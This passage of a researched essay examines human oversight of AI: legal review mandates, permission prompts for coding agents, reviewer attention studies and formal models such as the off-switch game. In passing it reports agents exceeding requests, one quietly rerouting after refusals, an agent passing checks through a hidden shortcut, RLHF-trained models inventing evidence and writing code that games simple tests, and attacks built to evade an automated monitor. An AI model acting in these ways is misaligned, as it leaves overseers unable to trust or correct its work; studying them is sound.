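American law offers a clearer example of a duty that no longer applies because a professional *could* review the machine's advice. The Food and Drug Administration normally regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt. To qualify, the software must work with medical information rather than analyse images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on them.

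A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug could be exempt if it shows the doctor the guideline, the test results and the reasoning behind the suggestion. A program that finds bleeding on a brain scan could not be exempt, however clear its explanation, because it analyses an image.

The exemption gives developers a good reason to make their software explain its advice. But it only requires that the software be designed to let doctors review that advice, so developers don't have to show that busy doctors open the explanation. In 2022 guidance, the agency warned that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software in urgent situations, when they have too little time to review its advice. The developer is exempt from a set of duties even if that review never happens, while the doctor still has a duty to her patient.

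A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a human to review the patient's case before a health insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI to process requests for care, but only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make these decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also open their AI tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance.

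A doctor who signed rejections in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, could not have considered each patient's history, so her signatures would be evidence against the insurer. Regulators would have to check the logs to discover this, and a doctor could evade that check by leaving each file open for two minutes while she did something else. Still, rejecting cheap tests was profitable for Cigna only if its doctors spent almost no time on them, so if the rule makes every denial need a real review, an insurer would often do better to pay the small claims.

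The California law is also deliberately one-sided, since an AI can approve care without a clinician but can't deny it without one. This reserves expensive human review for decisions where the patient stands to lose and the insurer stands to gain. The law does less to prevent unsafe approvals, which matter more when an AI prescribes a drug than when it approves payment for one.

A different California law, in force since January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm caused by AI. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies whether or not the defendant added a human reviewer. The defendant can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault.

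Under that last argument, a nominal reviewer still has some value. If the reviewer is the company's own employee, blaming her usually does little to help the company, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. An independent doctor who approved the AI's advice is more useful to a software company, which can ask the court to assign part of the fault to her. This gives the company a reason to want an outsider's name in the record, though it doesn't settle how jurors would divide the blame.

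### What insurers ask for

Standard American liability insurance forms do not make cover for AI conditional on a person signing off its output, though insurers could impose such a rule. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes forms that many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Where an insurer adds the broadest exclusion, it removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI, even if a person carefully reviewed and approved the output.

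Some specialist policies instead insure the AI system's performance. Munich Re has sold such insurance since 2018, and Armilla has offered a policy through Lloyd's of London since 2025. These policies generally pay when a system performs worse than an agreed standard, so the insurer needs tests of the system more than signatures from its overseer. An underwriter can still ask about human review or require it in a particular contract. These contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to know how common that requirement is, but neither the standard exclusions nor these performance policies make human sign-off a general condition of cover.

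Regulators give human involvement some weight when insurers use AI. Under a model bulletin that American state insurance commissioners adopted in 2023, insurers should match their controls to the risk their AI poses to consumers, and one factor in that risk is the extent of human involvement in the final decision. Considering human involvement is sensible if the person catches errors, but an insurer could cite a nominal reviewer to justify lighter controls elsewhere.

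In Bauer's model, a lack of insurance could make it harder to tell real reviewers from nominal ones. A provider can signal that its human backup is real by promising to pay if the work fails. If a job is worth $100,000 and the client could prove only half of all failures, the provider must promise at least $200,000 to fully compensate the client on average. A small firm without insurance may not have that money, so its promise would not be credible. An insurer's backing would not necessarily solve this. Bauer notes that cover from an insurer who never monitors the provider carries no information about the provider's quality. The model's numbers are calibrated assumptions, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised the legal interest that the larger promises would depend on.

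### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks bad drafting is only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three main approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, requiring that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often fail to judge how accurate an algorithm is.

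He also concludes from this that oversight rules create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. In his view, the rules also shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who is supposed to correct it.

A Wisconsin case fits the first of these conclusions. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as they received written warnings and did not treat the score as decisive. The court accepted a secret formula partly because judges kept their discretion, though nobody had shown that judges could tell when the formula was wrong. Utah's officials reasoned similarly when they cited physician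 review to justify letting Doctronic continue, though they at least used the reviews to collect evidence about the AI's mistakes.

Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule about people, since the lenders with a slider and the Swedish radiologists who read scans with AI both did well. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have dropped an algorithm if it could not have promised human oversight.

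He proposes instead that an agency, before using an algorithm, should have to justify its use for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would expose a reviewer who oversees in name only before the algorithm is deployed, provided that the agency's tests resembled the real job, including the queue of cases and the risk of being blamed.

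### What a mandate can still do

Even an imperfect reviewer can give people a way to contest a decision. A woman whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged for fraud may have a payslip that was missing from the algorithm's data. She needs someone who can read it and change the result, and that person can help her without being more accurate than the algorithm on average. This is a reason to require human review when people contest a decision, but it applies less to routine approvals that nobody disputes.

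A named person also gives investigators somebody to question. Jeffrey Stephan's robo-signed affidavits protected almost no borrowers, but because he had sworn them under his own name, lawyers could question him and help expose the practice. The benefit depended on investigators also examining the company that set his workload. If they had investigated only Stephan, he would have been the scapegoat that Green fears.

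The power to stop a system can also be valuable because a person may notice a disaster its designers never imagined. Citigroup's trader, for instance, cancelled the mistaken order after noticing an unexpected position on another screen. A hard limit would have worked better there, but it only blocks dangers somebody anticipated, so it makes sense to have both a limit and a person who can stop the system.

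These benefits are compatible with Green's proposal if human oversight supplements other safeguards. The AI Act largely follows that approach, because adding a reviewer does not excuse a provider from the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management. Green's criticism applies more strongly to the American software exemption, where the opportunity for human review replaces regulation of the device.

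Green and a defender of mandates might still disagree about Michigan's MIDAS system. Its fraud accusations were wrong less often when humans reviewed them than when they were automated. If human review was the reason, a mandate would have spared many innocent people. Green could reply that a system should not be used to accuse anyone if nearly half of its accusations are wrong even with human review.

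## Do people who approve AI agents' actions really review them?

A developer who works with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day while doing other work. Lawmakers who require human oversight usually picture a reviewer considering one decision, such as a refused loan or a denied insurance claim.

Suppose Ingrid Moen, the fictional engineer, asks a coding agent to find out why a program won't install. The agent proposes to run a script, and the software first shows her a *permission prompt*, a box with the command "python3 setup.py" and buttons to allow it once, allow such commands from now on, or refuse. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script, which the box doesn't show. If she allows such commands from now on, she also authorises later ones that nobody has seen yet.

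*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) argues that users often can't make an informed choice about an agent's actions. It attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than a preview of the changes or an outline of the plan would.

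### What Claude Code's users approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. People who gained from being consulted would keep the prompts on. A developer at her own keyboard wants to finish the task, and each prompt delays her, so the effort of answering outweighs any benefit from being asked.

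An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. To find out whether people are checking, somebody has to plant a *sentinel task*, a case with a known error, among the ordinary ones.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6 per cent). An automated check that uses an AI model to review the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of the table comes from subtraction.

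| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The automated check alone stopped 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch. Still, a person who saw only a few doubtful commands might read them more carefully than these testers, who had many prompts to read.

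The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains much of that decline, although the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue and habit can't explain most of the failures, because the testers let through about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

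### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default. It had a commercial reason to favour the change, because the check lets agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic advertises that users at business customers that adopted the check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

The testers had little reason to read closely. They weren't working on their own projects, and approving the planted prompt never ran anything dangerous, so they had almost nothing to gain or lose. Someone who could lose a month of her own work might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score.

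Evidence from real work avoids some of these problems. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under the automated check.

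But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice moves riskier work into the manual group. The comparison would also mislead if the safety systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than the other.

The automated check makes mistakes too. It missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past it. Anthropic then strengthened the check, partly by using some of these attacks, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

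Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of those cases it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged one later, so attentive people had presumably stopped some of them. Anthropic warns that the check can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

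The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes the remaining 11 per cent and asks for more independent confirmation that the check can resist malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. He responds by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

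### An experiment on incentives

Anthropic's test shows how rarely people with little at stake notice a dangerous command. It can't show how fees, blame or the hope of more work would change their answers, because it didn't vary any of them. Researchers could keep the commands, screens and session lengths the same and randomly give testers different terms:

- a flat payment for the session
- a fee for every prompt they answer
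- a deduction for each dangerous command they approve, but none for refusing a safe one
- a reward for correct answers of both kinds
- more paid work only if the developer whose agent they supervise is satisfied.

The prompts would have to include safe commands that look alarming, so that testers could wrongly refuse commands as well as wrongly approve them. If the deduction led testers to refuse more commands of both kinds without reading for longer, that would be defensive refusal. If they read for longer and refused mainly the dangerous commands, the threat of blame would have made them more attentive. Testers who depended on the developer's goodwill might read just as carefully and still approve more.

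Researchers could also let testers set how often the agent consults them. If testers paid per prompt asked for more prompts but did not stop more of the dangerous commands, the extra prompts would benefit them without making anyone safer. A study as large as Anthropic's would have about 210 people in each of these five groups, and would very likely detect a doubling of the 13.6 per cent rate. Some sessions should last for hours, because a bonus for accuracy may not keep people attentive for long.

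### Requests that people can understand

People can do much better than 13.6 per cent, even in a simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

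Yan's participants saw each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. They had only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for unrequested actions. Most people can also recognise an unwanted purchase more easily than a destructive command. Any of these differences could explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers. An artificial setting can't fully explain the testers' low rate, because Yan's setting was artificial too.

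Some of the remaining approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the group stopped about 68 per cent.

Yan gave another 44 participants an automated reviewer that let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved them 46 per cent of the time. A system can therefore consult a person about the right actions and still get little protection from the answers.

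The remaining 35 participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about as a result. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Being asked can apparently make people feel in charge even when they approve most of the unrequested actions.

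Approving a plan gives the user a different kind of influence. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies had a smaller advantage in helping users stop such actions once they were visible.

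This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands. A developer who corrects a plan gets the program she wants and avoids hours of rework, so she has a selfish reason to read it. But many of the rejected plans were probably safe and just not to the user's taste, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how well people would spot a dangerous one.

### Developers at work

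Interviews with developers describe what people do when the work is their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. They put more effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the result, where they relied on four shortcuts:

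- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating code that passes its tests as correct
- glancing over summaries and changes for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

With the last shortcut, developers check least where they are least able to notice an error unaided. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can read in full. But 17 interviews, mostly at one well-funded company, can't establish how common each shortcut is.

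In a larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. Some 77 per cent looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain wider powers, which is a reasonable way to ration attention. A third said they had become less careful over time.

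Deadlines also reduced scrutiny. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to test and ship the code without reading any of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that a user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. Under a deadline, she benefits from approving today, while customers or colleagues may bear most of the harm later. Her blame ratio is then below 1, and she approves too much even when she isn't tired.

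Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Anyone in this position may reasonably conclude that the next request isn't worth reading.

### Checking hard and still missing the error

People's accounts of their own care are weak evidence, as a laboratory study in Singapore demonstrated. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

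Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed, they were usually confident, giving themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
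| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

The other two participants who succeeded found the defect in less targeted ways, such as reading and editing the code. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would never show this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Most participants made some effort, so the main difficulty was knowing what to check. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, although these groups had only seven and six people. Motivation may also have mattered, as one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't justify more effort. Successful attempts took nearly twice as long as failed ones, but part of that time was spent on the repair.

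An overseer who feared blame might run more tests. If she didn't know which test would expose the problem, her record of checks would grow longer but the defect would remain. An employer who looked only at that record would think she had done well.

### Who answers for AI-written code?

Permission prompts control what an agent does while it works. The finished code often needs a separate approval, closer to a signature, before it joins a company's software. At Adobe and Nuro, which use Anthropic's automated check, agents work largely uninterrupted and then hand finished pull requests to engineers for review, so the human decision comes later and covers far more work at once.

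How closely people review an agent's work varies, even among those who take this review seriously. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approve every line, because colleagues rely on them to know exactly how the code works. Another reviewed an agent's changes to older software more strictly than changes made by a person. But some developers let the agent do anything on prototypes. Developers who care about their reputation among colleagues can thus have a reason to understand the code, because they will be embarrassed if they can't explain it in a meeting.

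People may be reviewing less closely elsewhere, too. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others in which pull requests written partly by AI went through faster, with fewer comments and reviews, than those written only by people. Reviewers may have been less careful, or the AI may have worked on simpler changes.

When such code fails, the person who approved it is easy to blame. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control". They argue that companies often give users a pause button without the knowledge or visibility to tell when to press it, which leaves users to take the blame. In one test, five agents working together exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about presidents' birthplaces. Anyone approving the answer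 would have had to read all of them to learn how the agents reached it.

The way employers assess reviewers could correct this or make it worse. If a company counts completed pull requests, a reviewer who holds one up looks slow, even if she has prevented a failure. Neither Dhanorkar and colleagues nor Salerno and colleagues recorded how employers assess the people who approve AI-written code, or what happened to anyone who approved a harmful change. A company could test whether its targets affect reviews by judging some teams on the number of changes they approve and others on the defects that appear after release, then planting the same errors in the code both groups review.

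### The fly that stood in for the group

Passi and Singh also describe a case in which human review worked. Researchers in a computational biology laboratory were testing whether AI agents could do ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the test's range for a correct answer.

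When the researchers examined how the agent had reached those numbers, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so checking only the final numbers would not have revealed the shortcut. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

These researchers had several advantages over a developer facing a permission prompt. They knew how the calculation should be done, could study the records after the agent had finished, and were there to find out where agents fail. Discovering the shortcut was therefore a success for them, though it would have delayed a developer with three hours left. This gave them a private interest in reviewing carefully, but we can't tell from one laboratory how much that interest contributed compared with their expertise and time.

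Reviewers also need to see that their corrections make a difference. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed AI conversations over three months. A filter that let them choose where to focus made the work more stimulating, and sharing with other tutors gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, because they couldn't see any effect on the AI system or the students. A tutor in that position can have little reason to read the next conversation closely, even if they are rested, skilled and well-meaning.

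## When should an AI agent consult an overseer who has private reasons to be asked?

If reviewers stop only some of an AI agent's dangerous actions, the agent should ask them only when their answers improve the result enough to justify asking. Computer scientists study this choice as *learning to defer*, in which a system either decides a case itself or refers it to an expert. Designers try to make the system refer the cases where the expert would do enough better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error is larger than the consultation fee.

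*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns this rule into a threshold. Suppose the loss from a mistake is four times the loss from asking. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75 per cent (1 − 1/4). At 80 per cent, the average loss is 0.8 from acting (0.2 × 4) and 1 from asking, so the agent should act.

Their model defines the right answer as whatever the person prefers, so the person is always right. Other methods allow for experts who make mistakes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes one that learns from a sample of the expert's decisions. If Ingrid Moen, the fictional engineer, refused half of all safe repairs, such a system could learn to send her fewer of them.

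But learning to defer usually assumes that the human never learns, as *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out. Moen might notice which answers bring her more requests. If nobody compares her answers with later outcomes, a system could treat frequent disagreement as a sign of expertise and send her more cases. A consultation fee would then give her a reason to disagree.

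The downside of asking also varies. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), it depends on how busy the experts are, since their capacity is limited. Moen's fee costs the deployer money but adds to her income, so an agent working for the deployer should count it as a cost. If the agent is meant to weigh everyone's interests equally, it should count only her effort and the delay against asking. The fee is then neither a cost nor a reason to ask her, because she gains what the deployer loses.

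### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a well-known argument that an agent can have good reason to accept oversight. A robot is considering an action worth u to a human, where u is negative if the action would harm her. The robot doesn't know u, but it has some idea of how likely each value is. It has three options, and E stands for the average over the values it considers possible:

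- Acting immediately is worth E[u].
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action and waiting for her answer is worth E[max(u, 0)].

The last value assumes that she knows u and decides rationally. She allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so the result is the larger of u and zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options if asking does not itself reduce the value. Its advantage over acting is the average harm she prevents. This advantage is zero if the robot is certain that the action is good, and positive if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

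The argument for waiting depends on the overseer deciding by u, the value of the action. If she pressed the off switch at random, waiting for her would never beat the better of the agent's other two options, acting at once and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also prove that, for a robot whose uncertainty about u follows a bell curve, waiting can be best only if the human is, on average, more likely to allow better actions. An overseer who approves everything or refuses everything fails this condition, because her answer carries no information about the action.

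Private incentives don't fit easily into this game, because the robot serves the same human who holds the switch. If she enjoyed being asked, the robot would be trying to provide that enjoyment too. Moen, however, approves actions that mostly affect customers. An agent that serves the customers should treat her answers as evidence about their interests, and give those answers less weight if her own interests affect them. If the agent served Moen instead, it might learn to send her more requests.

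Some distorted incentives would do no damage if the overseer knew exactly how each action would turn out. With a blame ratio of 10, for example, she would still gain from approving a success and lose from approving a failure, so she would choose correctly. Her approval threshold is too strict only when she is unsure. A reward for giving a particular answer is more dangerous because it can lead her to approve an action she knows is harmful.

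### When a flawed overseer is worth asking

In this illustration, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. The last overseer stops 13.6 per cent of bad actions, the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped planted commands.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 9 − 4 | 5 |
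| Asks a perfect overseer | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Asks one who refuses all bad actions and half the good ones | 4.5 − 1 | 3.5 |
| Asks one who approves all good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones | 9 − 3.46 − 1 | about 4.5 |

Asking either of the flawed overseers is worse than asking nobody. To be worth consulting, the defensive one would have to approve at least two-thirds of the good actions, and the lenient one would have to stop at least a quarter of the bad ones. The calculation doesn't include their motives, so an overseer who stops 13.6 per cent of bad actions is worth the same whether she is exhausted or hurrying to the next fee.

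The same overseer can be worth asking about a different action. If the bad outcome were −200, acting without asking would lose 11 on average, and doing nothing would be worth 0. Asking the defensive overseer would still be worth 3.5, making it the best option, while asking the lenient one would lose about 9.3.

Overseers' error rates also depend on what they see. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 24.2 per cent with a redesigned one that focused on consequences. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Their approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. Combined with the numbers in the table, these rates would make asking worth about 5.1 with the conventional prompt, hardly better than acting alone, and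 about 5.8 with the redesigned one. These estimates may be optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people could be less alert when only one in ten is unsafe.

### Do AI models ask at the right times?

To apply this calculation, an agent would have to notice when its overseer is unreliable and ask her less often. Current language models seem to do this badly. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. A correct answer earned one point, and points were deducted for asking. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own earned zero. The models still asked between 20.8 and 94.1 per cent of the time.

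The models also hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. When asking was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent, a model maximising its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The models' changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. If they make so little use of accuracy they are told about, they probably won't infer, without being told, that an overseer wants to be consulted to protect her job.

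Models differ greatly in how readily they ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. Two tended to act even when they were right only a little over half the time, while others preferred to ask even when they were right 90 per cent of the time. Models chose much better between acting and asking when they were told how bad a mistake would be compared with asking and given more time to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 per cent.

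Users complain more about agents that fail to ask than about agents that ask unnecessarily. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents' failures in Reddit posts. The agent took a consequential step without permission in 4.2 per cent of them and asked unnecessarily in 1.2 per cent. They found that the Reddit figures were a poor guide to how often users experience each failure. A needless question is also less memorable than a deleted file. The figures are still a reason to doubt that excessive asking is the main problem in ordinary use, although Utah's physicians considered 31 per cent of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious.

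### What training on approvals may teach

Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The ratings reflect what the raters like, which can differ from what is correct or safe.

Training models on human feedback can teach them to look right without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with this method, then asked people to judge their answers within three to ten minutes. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On reading questions, one version of the training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41 to 65 per cent. The trained models selected or invented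 supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

Wen and colleagues paid these evaluators more for correct judgements, so they had good reason to look for errors. An overseer who gains from signing quickly would presumably be easier to mislead. An agent trained on overseers' approvals would likewise word its permission requests misleadingly, for example by describing a risky deletion as routine tidying, though this is a prediction and has not yet been observed.

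Another prediction is that such an agent would ask too often. If overseers rate it slightly higher whenever it consults them, training rewards the asking itself. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) used this mechanism deliberately in a system that either chose an antibiotic or deferred to a doctor. Deferring earned the reward for the doctor's choice plus an adjustable bonus that controlled how strongly the system favoured deferral. Overseers who like being asked could add a similar bonus without anyone intending it.

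Some evidence from ordinary training counts against this prediction. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites earlier research that traced models' failure to ask clarifying questions to the human preferences used in training. People who rate a chatbot's replies may prefer answers over clarifying questions, and they don't usually earn anything from being asked. You et al. observed excessive asking but didn't trace it to approval training. To test the prediction, researchers could train identical agents on ratings from two groups of overseers, one paid per consultation and the other paid a flat amount, and compare how often the agents ask.

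An agent might also mistake an overseer's wish to be asked for a wish to prevent harm. Suppose Moen gives high ratings to agents that check with her before restarting anything. Her ratings would look the same whether she feared outages or losing her job. An agent trained on those ratings alone could not tell which she feared, and might keep asking her after an automated test had made the restarts safe. This is also a prediction. Knowing whether she is equally happy when a competent colleague answers the question would help distinguish the two motives.

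The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when people asked "Are you sure?", a question that gave no information about the answer. The models may have learned from training that a challenge usually means a mistake. If so, an overseer who questions everything to look useful could lead them to replace correct answers with worse ones.

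### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. She can't stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on its willingness to ask.

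Overman and Bayati prove that more autonomy for the agent cannot harm the human if two conditions hold. First, each player's payoff must be the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices don't affect. Second, the human's private part must not fall when the agent stops asking. They call this second condition the *ask-burden assumption*, since it describes a person for whom questions are a burden or make no difference.

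The private part of the agent's utility doesn't depend on its own choices, so if the agent gains by acting without asking, the shared part must have risen. The human gets the same increase, and the private part of her utility hasn't fallen, so she can't be worse off.

Paying the overseer to be consulted can break the second condition. Suppose that when the agent stops asking, the shared part rises by 2 and the human saves effort worth 1, so she gains 3. If she also loses a fee of 4, she ends up 1 worse off, even though the agent is better off and the shared result has improved. In the simplest case, the overseer approves everything, so asking her never changes what happens, but she loses income when the agent stops asking.

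The "human" in this theorem is the overseer, and the customers or patients whom the actions affect are not players. A broken guarantee therefore doesn't mean the agent should ask more, because the only harm may be the overseer's lost fees. If a designer restored the guarantee by having the agent ask her more questions, the deployer would be paying to protect her income.

Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose interests differ slightly. If each player's private reward is at most κ per step, more autonomy that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a large loss for the human, even when the private reward for each question is small, if the work goes on long enough.

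In the main experiment, agents learned to ask in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and only 3.9 per cent of safe ones. A language model played the human, and both players received the same reward, which included a penalty for asking. The experiment shows that two cooperative players can learn when to consult each other, but it doesn't test what happens when one of them is rewarded for each question.

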